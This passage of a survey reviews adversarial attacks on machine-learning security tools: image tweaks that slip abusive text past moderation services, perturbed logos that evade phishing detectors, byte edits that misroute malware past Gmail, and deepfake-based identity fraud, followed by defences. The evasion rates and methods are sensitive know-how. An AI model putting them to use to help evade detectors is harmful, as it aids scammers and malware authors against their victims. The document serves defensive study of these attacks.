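| Whole picture turned by 45° | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Mirrored picture | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
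| Blurred picture | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Scribbles over the text | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| Harmless photographs added around it | 100% | 0% | 72% | 10% | 6% |

Most changes worked well against some services and badly against others. Lines through the text always got past Tencent's service but never Baidu's, while rotating the whole image had nearly the opposite effect. Someone who tested a disguise on one service would therefore learn little about how it would do against another. Mirroring and blurring worked almost everywhere, but they also make the text harder for people to read. A group whose members know to flip the image can accept that, but an advertiser would lose most readers.

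All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 50% could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction, though the largest differences between services are far bigger.

It is harder to tell how much of the failure comes from the changes. Wang and colleagues used only sentences that the service had already classified as harmful, but they don't make clear whether it received them as text or as plain pictures. They report that the services detected 97.8% of 150 harmful pictures from the internet, but some of these were pornographic images, which an image model might recognise without reading any text. The figure therefore does not reliably show how often the services would detect the same sentences in unaltered pictures.

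A research filter that combined Tesseract with an open-source text classifier did worse than most of the services. It missed at least 44% of the abusive pictures after each of the 21 changes, and after eleven of the changes it missed every picture. The researchers then retrained both parts on 1,000 pictures that had fooled a filter of this kind. The retrained filter missed between 4% and 36% of the pictures, depending on the change, and mirrored text remained the hardest.

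The classifier's accuracy on unaltered messages stayed about the same. However, the researchers labelled all the text they added to the training data as harmful, so a classifier could lower its error rate on such a test simply by learning that garbled text is suspicious. To rule that out, the test would need to include harmless messages with the same disguises, and the paper doesn't report any.

This test used versions of the services from 2022 and early 2023, and their owners have probably changed them since. ArmorOCR and its base model scored low on SmuggleBench, which suggests that the underlying problem remained in 2026, though neither model is a commercial moderation service.

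### Matching a page to a brand

A phishing page imitates a page from a company the victim trusts, usually to steal a password. It may contain no suspicious words, because a genuine login page also asks for a password. Visual detectors therefore look for a mismatch between the brand on the page and the owner of its address.

Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, describe how software detects phishing pages by their logos. The software takes a screenshot of the page and finds the logo in it. A neural network then compares the logo with those of a fixed set of well-known brands. If it finds a match, the software checks whether the page's address belongs to that brand. A page with PayPal's logo at an address that isn't PayPal's counts as phishing. A set of 181 brands reportedly covers 99% of phishing pages.

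Many of these networks turn each logo into an embedding and use cosine similarity, as face matchers do. With s as the highest similarity to any stored logo, the rule is

phishing if s ≥ τ and the address does not belong to the matching brand

If s falls below the threshold τ, the detector treats the brand as unknown and accepts the page, because most web pages have unfamiliar logos and flagging them all would make the tool useless. The attacker therefore only has to prevent a match, as in a dodging attack.

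Earlier detectors compared whole screenshots, so they needed examples of many possible page designs. *Phishpedia* (2021), which introduced a widely studied logo detector, explains that logos stay recognisable when a page's design changes. An older way of matching logos, which compared distinctive points in two images, could produce false matches. In one example, it matched a Verizon logo to a page that didn't contain it.

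*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using detectors given the same knowledge of brands. On 312,355 phishing pages that imitated 110 known brands, Phishpedia caught 88%, while VisualPhishNet, a screenshot detector, caught 41%. Phishpedia also wrongly flagged 16% of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate pages. PhishIntention, a related detector that also looks for a login form, flagged none of the legitimate pages but caught only 66% of the phishing pages. An attacker can try to evade PhishIntention by hiding the form as well as the logo.

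### Altering the logo

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to add faint perturbations to logos. For each brand i, the recognition model gives a probability pᵢ, and the training target was

pᵢ′ = min(pᵢ, 0.5)

For example, if the model assigned a 97% probability to a logo being PayPal's, the target was 50%. Any brand already below 50% kept its value. The detectors required a probability above 80% for a match, so the target was well below their threshold. After training, the network could alter a new logo in about 0.7 seconds without a new search. Training took between eight minutes and twelve hours on one computer, depending on the model under attack.

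The experiments covered two transformer recognition models, ViT and Swin, and a Siamese network like the one in Phishpedia. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of unfamiliar logos to a protected brand. When the attacker had trained on the same type of model as the detector, about 95% of the altered logos went unrecognized.

Perturbations trained on ViT transferred best, and their lowest evasion rate against any model tested was 42%, against the Siamese networks. Perturbations trained on the other models were much less effective against ViT, so an attacker has to choose the right surrogate. The evasion rates include any logos that a model would have missed without a perturbation. This matters more for ViT and Swin, which recognised fewer unaltered logos than the Siamese networks at the same false-alarm rate.

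The altered logo also has to look genuine to people. Thirty students compared original and altered logos side by side, and 66% of their answers rated the two as similar, while 10% rated them as different. For pairs of identical logos, 95% of the answers were "similar", so the students noticed some of the changes. A phishing victim would probably notice fewer because they would have no original to compare. A larger survey of 287 online workers is difficult to use because its description is contradictory. A score of 5 is defined as "similar" and the reported averages are below 3, but the stated conclusion is that people found the logos similar.

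Adversarial training gave ViT much less protection once attackers adapted to it. Lee and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% or 70% of the model's training logos with altered ones. Against an attacker who didn't know that the model had changed, the evasion rate fell from over 80% to below 20%. When the researchers trained a new perturbation network against each hardened model, evasion rose again to about 90%, 80% and 60%, respectively.

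All these rates are for logo images on their own. A working detector first has to find the logo on a page, and it may crop or resize it differently from the attacker's version. Ji and colleagues tested complete detectors by putting altered logos back into screenshots of 110 brands' pages, which they paired with look-alike addresses. The table gives the share that each detector flagged as phishing.

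| Logo on the page | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Lee's perturbation, trained on ViT | 52.7% | 20.1% |
| Lee's perturbation, trained on Swin | 62.1% | 22.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner perturbation | 60.9% | 20.7% |
| Different colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| No logo | 11.4% | 0.8% |

The perturbations were far less effective here than in the tests of separate logos. Lee's ViT version reduced Phishpedia's detections by about 22%, compared with an evasion rate of at least 42% in the original experiment. The retrained model and the whole-page processing may both have contributed to the difference. Changing the logo's colours, with no optimisation, reduced detections by almost three-quarters. Phishers can and do make visible changes like this, so many of them don't need faint perturbations.

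An attacker can change a brand's logo on a phishing page as long as the victim still believes the page belongs to the brand. In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024) used an image-generating model to redesign logos, and also changed the fonts of logos that consist of text. They report that people overlook even large changes if the logo keeps its meaning, and that the resulting pages got past leading detectors.

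A detector that compares whole pages is less sensitive to the logo. In Ji's test, VisualPhishNet flagged 27% of the pages with their original logos and 25% with the logos removed. The rate changed little because the rest of the screenshot stayed the same. VisualPhishNet still isn't a good replacement, because it missed about three-quarters of the pages in both cases.

### Perturbing the picture and the text together

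Some scam pages claim that the visitor's computer has a virus, offer fake software or announce a lottery win, without imitating a known brand. PP3D, the browser extension built by King and colleagues, targets these pages and leaves password theft to other detectors.

PP3D follows the chain described above, except that a small neural network replaces the fixed rule. The extension takes a screenshot, shrinks it to fit within 960 by 540 pixels and extracts the text with Tesseract. One network turns the screenshot into 576 numbers, and another turns the text into 128. A final network takes all 704 numbers and outputs the probability that the page is a scam. In principle, it can learn to weight the screenshot and the text differently from page to page.

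Without an attack, PP3D caught over 99% of scam pages at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It still caught 97.8% of a small set of pages collected months later from ten new scam campaigns.

For the adversarial test, the researchers altered the screenshots with projected gradient descent, using full knowledge of the image model. They also had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the transcripts to imitate what an attack on the OCR software might produce. Each of the five levels combined a stronger perturbation with more heavily altered text than the level before. The text had small typing errors at level 1, a reversed meaning at level 4, and little readable meaning at level 5. The table gives the share of scam pages that PP3D caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

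| Level | Largest pixel change | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2/255 | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4/255 | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8/255 | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 16/255 | 56.4% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 32/255 | 4.0% | 99.4% |

At level 5, the highest, the original model caught only 4% of the scam pages. The perturbation was clearly visible at that strength, but a scam page can still work with some visual noise as long as its warning remains convincing. King and colleagues changed the pictures and texts together at every level and reported no results for either alone, so it is unclear whether detection fell mainly because of the stronger perturbation or the nearly meaningless text.

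A real attacker would also face a harder problem than the test suggests. One perturbation δ has to produce both effects:

minimise P(scam | x + δ, OCR(x + δ)), with δ in S

In the experiment, the researchers gave the model an altered screenshot x + δ and a separately written text t′. They did not check whether Tesseract would produce t′ from that screenshot, or from any screenshot that still looked convincing. Changes that mislead the picture model might leave the transcript correct, and changes that mislead Tesseract might make the page look more suspicious. A scammer also controls only the page, and the final screenshot depends on the size of the visitor's screen as well. The 4% detection rate measures how badly the model fails when both of its inputs are wrong, but not how often an attacker could make both wrong with a web page.

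The results after adversarial training are impressive but have a similar gap. The researchers added equal numbers of examples from the five levels to the training data, then tested the model on the same levels, with the same method of perturbing pictures and the same kind of rewritten text. They did not test other changes, such as a new layout or a strong pattern in one corner of the page.

They also don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations against the retrained model. If they reused the old perturbations, the detection rates of 98% and above show only that the retrained model resists attacks designed for the old one. Lee's hardened logo models also passed that kind of test, with evasion below 20%, but new attacks raised evasion to between 60% and 90%. PP3D might hold up better because its training included several strengths of attack, but testing this would require perturbations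 computed against the retrained model.

An attacker may also be able to avoid the model. To save time, PP3D accepts any page on the 100,000 most popular web domains without analysing it. Scammers rarely own such a domain, but some popular sites let users publish their own pages. A scam page placed there would need no perturbation to be accepted.

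## Tests on live systems and records of real attacks

A successful laboratory test doesn't show that criminals use an attack, because a scammer who can get a page accepted without any perturbation has little reason to compute one.

Researchers can attack a working product with its owner's permission. A successful test shows that the attack is possible, but not that anyone else has tried it. Security companies collect pages and files from real attackers. These show which tricks attackers use, but only in attacks that somebody noticed. Reports from police, courts and victims show that a crime succeeded, but they seldom explain in detail why the software failed.

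### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's malware checks

Gmail first checks an attachment for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, it identifies the file type and sends the attachment to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner. One tool it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released as open source. Magika reads bytes rather than images, but it is relevant here because researchers followed an attack on it through a whole production system.

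*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes Magika mistake a malicious file for another type. Gmail then sends the file to the wrong scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the right one. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. The published copy had the same weights as the one in Gmail, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack. They used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried new values for them and kept the change that misled the model most.

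When researchers could change any byte, five changes misled Magika on 90% of 1,130 test files. Many of those changes would have broken the files, so the researchers then altered only bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, was enough in 90% of cases. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

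The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that Gmail delivered. For a file that reaches Magika,

P(delivery) = P(no signature found) × P(wrong scanner) × P(wrong scanner misses it)

where each probability assumes that the file has passed the stage before. Misleading Magika affects only the second term, and other type checks can still send the file to the right scanner. Gmail also used file names. It blocked files named as Windows programs at once, and it appeared to send files named as PDFs straight to the PDF scanner without relying on Magika.

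Nasr and colleagues tested Gmail itself with one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus programs didn't detect it. They removed the extension from its name and altered the file to mislead both Magika and older type checks. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have had to restore the extension first. They state that Gmail would catch such a file without the alterations, but they don't report sending an unaltered copy of this PDF in the same way. The test shows that malware could get through by this route, but one file isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

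In the researchers' tests, retraining the model and keeping the new weights private did not fully protect it. Ten byte changes computed on one surrogate model still misled a retrained model 35% of the time, and attackers could improve on that by training more surrogates. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it prepared the model for ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it prepared the model for 15.

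Google adopted a defense that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs, but one round leaves enough for the model to learn from. An attacker without the key can't reproduce the scrambling, so changes computed on a surrogate model transfer poorly. Even with 512 surrogates and 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

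Google has added this defence to Gmail, so the published attack should no longer work. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system, or enough queries to search for a weakness directly, could still succeed.

### What phishers changed on pages that got through

To find the tricks that real phishers use, Ji and colleagues manually reviewed 6,000 cases in which a detector had missed a phishing page, with 1,000 chosen at random from each of six detectors. The pages had been reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023.

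The reviewers could assign causes only for the four detectors that rely on logos. The table adds up their findings for those 4,000 misses.

| What the reviewers found | Misses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logo similar to the brand's own | 1,598 | 40% |
| Version of the logo missing from the detector's list | 458 | 11% |
| Logo combined with other logos | 282 | 7% |
| Text added elsewhere on the page | 281 | 7% |
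| Logo removed | 217 | 5% |
| Different background behind the logo | 216 | 5% |
| Different colours in the logo | 203 | 5% |
| Logo moved | 147 | 4% |
| Pop-up or blurring | 138 | 3% |
| Other visible differences | About 460 | 12% |

Not all of these differences were attempts to evade detection. A logo may be missing from a detector's list because the brand redesigned it or the phisher copied an old page. Pop-ups included cookie notices and advertisements, which are also common on legitimate sites.

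Phishers also changed the login area. Some reworded or recoloured the form, and others replaced it with another site's login or a QR code. These changes aren't counted separately in the totals, but they may explain many of the misses by PhishIntention, which looks for a login form as well as a logo. In 377 of its misses, the logo looked right and the detector had found it. Only 28 of these remained after Ji and colleagues excluded pages that had failed its other checks, including the login-form check.

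Computed perturbations would most likely be found among the misses that had no such explanation. The four detectors had 934 of these, but 633 came from PhishZoo, which doesn't use a neural network. In 279 of the other 301, the similarity score was between 0.6 and the detector's threshold, which was 0.7 or 0.83. Ji and colleagues write that their findings "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation".

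The scores are weak evidence that the missed logos had been perturbed. Every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and an unfamiliar but unperturbed version of a logo could easily score in the same range. The researchers also compared the logos with reference images on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and 299 of the 301 scored below 0.7. Many may therefore have been different versions of the logo, though the researchers had to guess which original the phisher had used.

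A better test would compare the phisher's logo with the original to isolate the changes, then check whether those changes lower the score much more than random noise of the same strength. Ji and colleagues don't report doing this. Elsewhere in the paper they describe five kinds of computed perturbation as "observed in real phishing attacks", but their review identifies no page that contained one. Most of the misses had visible explanations, and it's unclear whether the rest involved computed perturbations.

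Illicit advertisers have also relied on visible changes. *Stealthy Porn* (2019) examined about four million images from social media and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements altered to get past filters for explicit content. The noise and distortion were obvious, but the pictures still attracted customers, so the advertisers did not need to make the changes subtle.

### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

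In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) generalized from observations like these, arguing that attackers choose the easiest method that works and that simple tricks often work. Security teams therefore have little reason to make computed perturbations a top priority. The group, which included researchers from universities and industry, supported the argument with cases from working systems.

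The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then got data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers closely examined a small number of the rest and found techniques that "have been known for decades", such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds.

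Another case concerned Facebook's multi-layered spam filter. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker who changes one detail can't easily tell whether it helped. This makes the query-based attacks in the research literature much harder to carry out.

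The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of human effort. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

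The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The researchers end their own presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their sample of phishing pages also leaves out the most successful evasions, whatever method produced them. The sample consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A highly effective perturbation would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so nobody would have sent it to an expert.

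Researchers in neighbouring fields still rely on this work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites it to support the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. The original search went no later than 2022, so the citation adds no evidence about attacks since then.

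### Whether people notice

A phishing page has to fool a person after it gets past the software. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pages fool people, using 470 participants in the United States. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of them from legitimate pages. For half the participants, the remaining eight showed ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and four that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector.

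| Page | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | 86% to 88% |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory page with added typing errors | 85% |
| Laboratory page with another change | 50% to 56% |

The other laboratory changes were a row of pictures at the foot of the page, a password that stayed visible during typing, and a new background image. People hardly noticed them. Only 4% of the analysed comments on pages with a new background mentioned it. Typing errors did much more to reveal that a page was fake, although they changed its appearance far less. If these alterations were ranked by the limits on pixel changes that researchers use, the order would be almost the opposite.

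The study shows that an attacker can make conspicuous changes without alerting many victims, but not whether people notice perturbed logos. This is because the laboratory changes evaded a detector that analysed the page's code, and none of them was a faint perturbation of an image.

The real evasive pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, perhaps because some had blurred logos or odd layouts. The comparison isn't exact, because those pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands in the study and the ordinary phishing pages covered all 15. Even so, losing some credibility can be a good bargain for the phisher. Suppose a detector catches 88% of ordinary phishing pages, as Phishpedia did for brands it knew. If people then miss 49% of the pages that get through, the chance that a page fools both is

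0.12 × 0.49 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. An evasive page that always passes the detector and fools 37% of people is about six times as effective.

Both rates for people are probably too low, because Yuan and colleagues told the participants that the study was about phishing. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, gave 126 people no such warning. They used real pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a commercial detector. Some pages fooled most participants, including computing experts, while most participants easily recognised others. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, so getting past the detector evidently didn't require much skill.

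### Fraud against identity checks

Criminals have defeated remote identity checks, but public accounts usually describe the fraud in too little detail to establish whether they computed a perturbation.

Hong Kong police said in 2024 that fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. They used deepfakes to get past face recognition at least 20 times. A deepfake of the cardholder is meant to resemble the photograph on the card, so it may match without any adversarial perturbation. It is unknown whether anyone added one to defeat a liveness check.

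In a case that became public in Shanghai in 2021, two people bought photographs of strangers and animated them to make the faces appear to nod and blink. They used a modified phone to feed the videos into a government tax system's face check in place of the camera image, then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The animation and the modified phone are enough to explain how they passed the check. The published accounts mention no adversarial perturbation, though they don't rule one out.

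A third method involved forged documents. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey claimed unemployment benefits from California in other people's names. He passed the identity check with forged driving licences that carried the victims' details and his own photograph, and he wore wigs in some of the pictures. Because his face matched the one on the licence, he didn't need a perturbation to fool the face matcher, which effectively rules one out. It is unknown whether anything besides ordinary forgery helped the licences pass.

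Feeding a video directly into the check could also help future attackers, because it turns a physical attack into a digital one. A faint perturbation would be much more practical in the video than on a person's face, and the attacker could combine it with a deepfake that already matches the target's face.

### What the missing records can rule out

Investigators probably don't normally recognise a computed perturbation, so the lack of a confirmed case is not strong evidence that no such attack has happened. To recognise one, they need the exact image that the tool received, and preferably a copy of the model. A bank that discovers a false account may have kept only a compressed copy of the picture, and its investigators have more reason to trace the money than to analyse the pixels.

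Suppose N attacks succeed, and each has a probability q of ending up in a public record as an adversarial attack. If the cases are independent, the chance that no record exists is

P(no record) = (1 − q)ᴺ

If 1,000 attacks succeeded and investigators had a one in 1,000 chance of recognising each, the chance that they would recognise none is about 37%. If they had a one in 100 chance of recognising each, it is about 0.004%. The absence of reports is therefore informative only if investigators recognise such attacks reasonably often, and nobody has measured how often they do.

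Collections of samples avoid part of this problem, because experts examine the pages themselves. The project behind *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* released screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages. If these were a random sample and none contained a computed perturbation, as many as 3% of such pages could still contain one, since a sample of 100 would miss a technique that common about 5% of the time. That would be 270 of the 9,000 uncertain pages in one month. The data make it unlikely that computed perturbations were common among such pages in 2022, but they don't rule out occasional use.

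Other collections depend on victims noticing the attack. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months and that recipients had recognised and reported. An email that got past the filters and fooled the recipient would be missing unless someone reported it later.

The economic argument doesn't rely on complete records. If a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, a computed perturbation is worth using only when

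V × (p₂ − p₁) > c₂ − c₁

where p₁ and c₁ are the success rate and cost of a simple trick, and p₂ and c₂ are those of the perturbation. Suppose a phishing page that gets through earns $500. Changing the logo's colours costs $1 and works 60% of the time, while a computed perturbation costs $200 and works 95% of the time. The perturbation earns an extra $175 on average but costs an extra $199, so the phisher should change the colours. This is a good reason to expect few computed attacks where simple ones still work.

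The perturbation becomes the better choice if the attacker can reuse the work. If the $200 pays for software that perturbs 1,000 logos, for example, the cost per page falls to 20 cents. The comparison also changes when defenders block the simple tricks, because p₁ falls. An argument based on today's cheapest method can therefore stop applying even if attacks don't improve.

A computed attack may already have been the easier option against Gmail. Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading Magika, Gmail's file-type classifier, took less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, so the researchers could develop the attack on their own computers before sending anything. Tesseract and several widely used face recognition models are also public, so an attacker would have much the same advantage against any security product that uses one of them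 unchanged.

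## Defences that apply to several tools

A vendor can make attacks harder to prepare by keeping a model's weights private, but an attacker can still search for the model's weaknesses by querying the tool or attacking a surrogate model. Some defences make the model harder to mislead, while others detect the attacker's search or use evidence that an altered image can't affect.

### Adversarial training

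Developers can use adversarial training with any of these models. As in the min-max problem described for malware images, it aims to keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation in the allowed set S. For each batch of examples, an attack such as projected gradient descent searches for the perturbations that most increase the loss with the current weights. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered examples. If the attack takes ten steps, each adjustment needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Computing the attacks only once, as *COPYCAT* did, takes less computation but trains the model on attacks against an earlier version of itself.

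The attack used in training makes only changes within S, so the model isn't trained to resist any others. A face matcher trained on faint noise across the whole picture may still fail when a sticker completely changes a few hundred pixels. Malware detectors have the same limitation. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that Lucas and colleagues trained on weak versions of three attacks, and reports that such training doesn't protect against strong attacks of other kinds.

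A developer can enlarge S by training on several attacks at once. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured the effect on Android malware detectors. The detectors used no images and represented each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. The attacker knew the whole model and tried to change as few features as possible.

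| Training | Harmless apps flagged | Malware missed without an attack | Evasion with up to 10 changes | Evasion with any number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 2.1% | 94.8% | 100% |
| One kind of attack | 6.5% | 1.1% | 51.4% | 99.5% |
| Mixture of attacks | 9.6% | 0.8% | 23.3% | 96.6% |

Training on a mixture of attacks raised the median number of changes needed to evade detection from 4 to 30, but an attacker willing to make more changes nearly always succeeded. The training also tripled the false alarms. Some of the improvement may come from the detector labelling more apps as malicious overall, which an operator could also achieve by lowering the threshold. Comparing the detectors at the same false-alarm rate would show how much the training contributed.

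### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove that small changes to a particular input won't alter the tool's answer, which adversarial training can't do. The tool makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If two images are nearly the same, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so any classifier must give each possible answer a similar share of the vote for both images. A small perturbation therefore can't change the answer when the majority is large.

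Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how large a change the majority can withstand when the noise follows a normal distribution:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ at 0.3, the certified radius is

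R = 0.15 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.38

No perturbation with an L2 size below 0.38 can change the majority answer. More noise would increase this 0.38 radius if the votes stayed the same, but noise also hides detail and tends to make the vote closer.

The tool can only estimate these probabilities from a limited number of copies. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 copies receive the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability could be as low as about 0.78. With only two possible answers, the formula becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the radius falls to about 0.23.

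Even an L2 distance of 0.38 is small for an image. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 0.0017 to every pixel, which is less than half a step on the 255-step scale. Changing every pixel by two steps gives an L2 distance of 1.76, well outside the guarantee.

Data appended to a program goes much further beyond it. Turning one black pixel white is already a distance of 1. If the added bytes change half the picture's pixels by 0.3 each, the distance is

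0.3 × √25,088 ≈ 47.5

or more than 120 times the certified radius. The guarantee remains true, but it doesn't cover the changes a malware author is likely to make.

### Guarantees measured in bytes

A useful guarantee for malware has to specify how many bytes an attacker can add or replace. A method by Huang and colleagues randomly deletes bytes from each copy of the file instead of adding noise to pixels. Gibert and colleagues report that this method could certify 91% accuracy against edits of up to 128 bytes, whereas practical attacks usually change thousands.

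Their own method divides the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. An attacker who changes one block of p bytes can affect at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where z is the chunk size and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra chunk allows for a block that starts partway through one. If n_m chunks vote malicious and n_b vote harmless, the verdict is safe when

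n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ for overwritten bytes

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ for added bytes

Overwriting a chunk can replace a malicious vote with a harmless one, which narrows the margin by two votes. If a file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes and 90 vote malicious, the file is still judged malicious after an attacker either overwrites any block of up to 19,968 bytes (39% of the file) or adds any block of up to 40,448 bytes (79%). The software first pads each section to a whole number of chunks so that data added between sections doesn't shift the later chunks.

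The table gives the results for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, tested on Windows files of up to 1 MB. Certified accuracy is the share of files that the detector classifies correctly and is guaranteed to still classify correctly after any change of the given size.

| Size of the change, relative to the file | Certified accuracy, overwritten block | Certified accuracy, added block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
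| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These guarantees cover far more than 128 bytes, but they end when the added data is as large as the original file, because the attacker can then add as many "harmless" votes as the original had chunks. COPYCAT's largest addition to the Windows malware, 4.4 MB, would be 44 times the size of a 100 KB program. Scattered changes also weaken the guarantees, since a hundred separate two-byte edits can change up to 200 chunks if each crosses a chunk boundary. Padding whole sections wouldn't help against instructions inserted throughout the code, as in Benkraouda's attack.

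Giri and colleagues apply smoothing to 2,381 features extracted from each Windows program. Their detector removes some groups of features, adds noise to some of the rest and takes a vote over 50 copies. When a program rewrote the malware's code without changing its behaviour, the undefended detector caught 99.80% of the samples and the smoothed one 99.86%. A large difference appeared only when the researchers also disturbed the features at random. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the undefended detector caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%.

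Testing with random disturbances gives much weaker evidence of robustness than testing with an attack designed to mislead the detector. The certificate is also doubtful because the formula for R assumes Gaussian noise on every input value, but this method adds noise to only some features and deletes others. Showing that the same radius applies would require a separate proof.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows malware detectors and tests whether certified methods help against larger attacks. The robustness score in the table averages the detection rate over changes of a few bytes to several megabytes. The next column gives the F1 score on programs dated about one to four years after the newest training data. The times are calculated from the published speed scores.

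| Detector | Robustness, from 0 to 1 | F1 on later programs | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using extracted features | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.14 s |
| BBDnn, a network that reads bytes | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.02 s |
| BBDnn with chunk voting | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.01 s |
| BBDnn with random deletion | 0.61 | 0.58 | 3 s |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.02 s |
| MalConv with chunk voting | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.01 s |
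| Image classifier (ResNet18) | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.05 s |

Chunk voting made both networks less robust on this measure. One of the attacks inserted parts of legitimate programs, and chunks containing them are likely to vote harmless. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, because the score gives a lot of weight to additions too large for the guarantees to cover. Ponte and colleagues attacked the certified detectors only with files prepared against other models, because direct attacks would have taken too much computing power. Direct attacks might have lowered the detectors' scores further.

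The image classifier failed even against the two weakest attacks, which rewrote an old part of the header or inserted a small block after it. Ponte and colleagues advise against using such classifiers in production. BBDnn may have scored high partly because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so it never receives data inserted after that point. The decision trees did best overall. They use information such as a program's imported functions and the layout of its sections, which a picture of the bytes represents poorly.

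### Detecting the search for an adversarial example

A black-box attacker often starts with one input and sends the tool many slightly different versions. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares each new query with earlier ones to detect an attack before it succeeds. *Blacklight* (2020) makes the comparison faster by storing a short fingerprint of each query and flagging any new query whose fingerprint largely matches an earlier one.

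According to *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025), an attack called OARS got past several of these monitors, including Blacklight. OARS uses each rejection to adjust its later queries until the monitor accepts them.

Park and colleagues therefore compare the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. If xᵢ is the latest query, their measure is

DS = cos(δᵢ₋₁, δᵢ), with δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁

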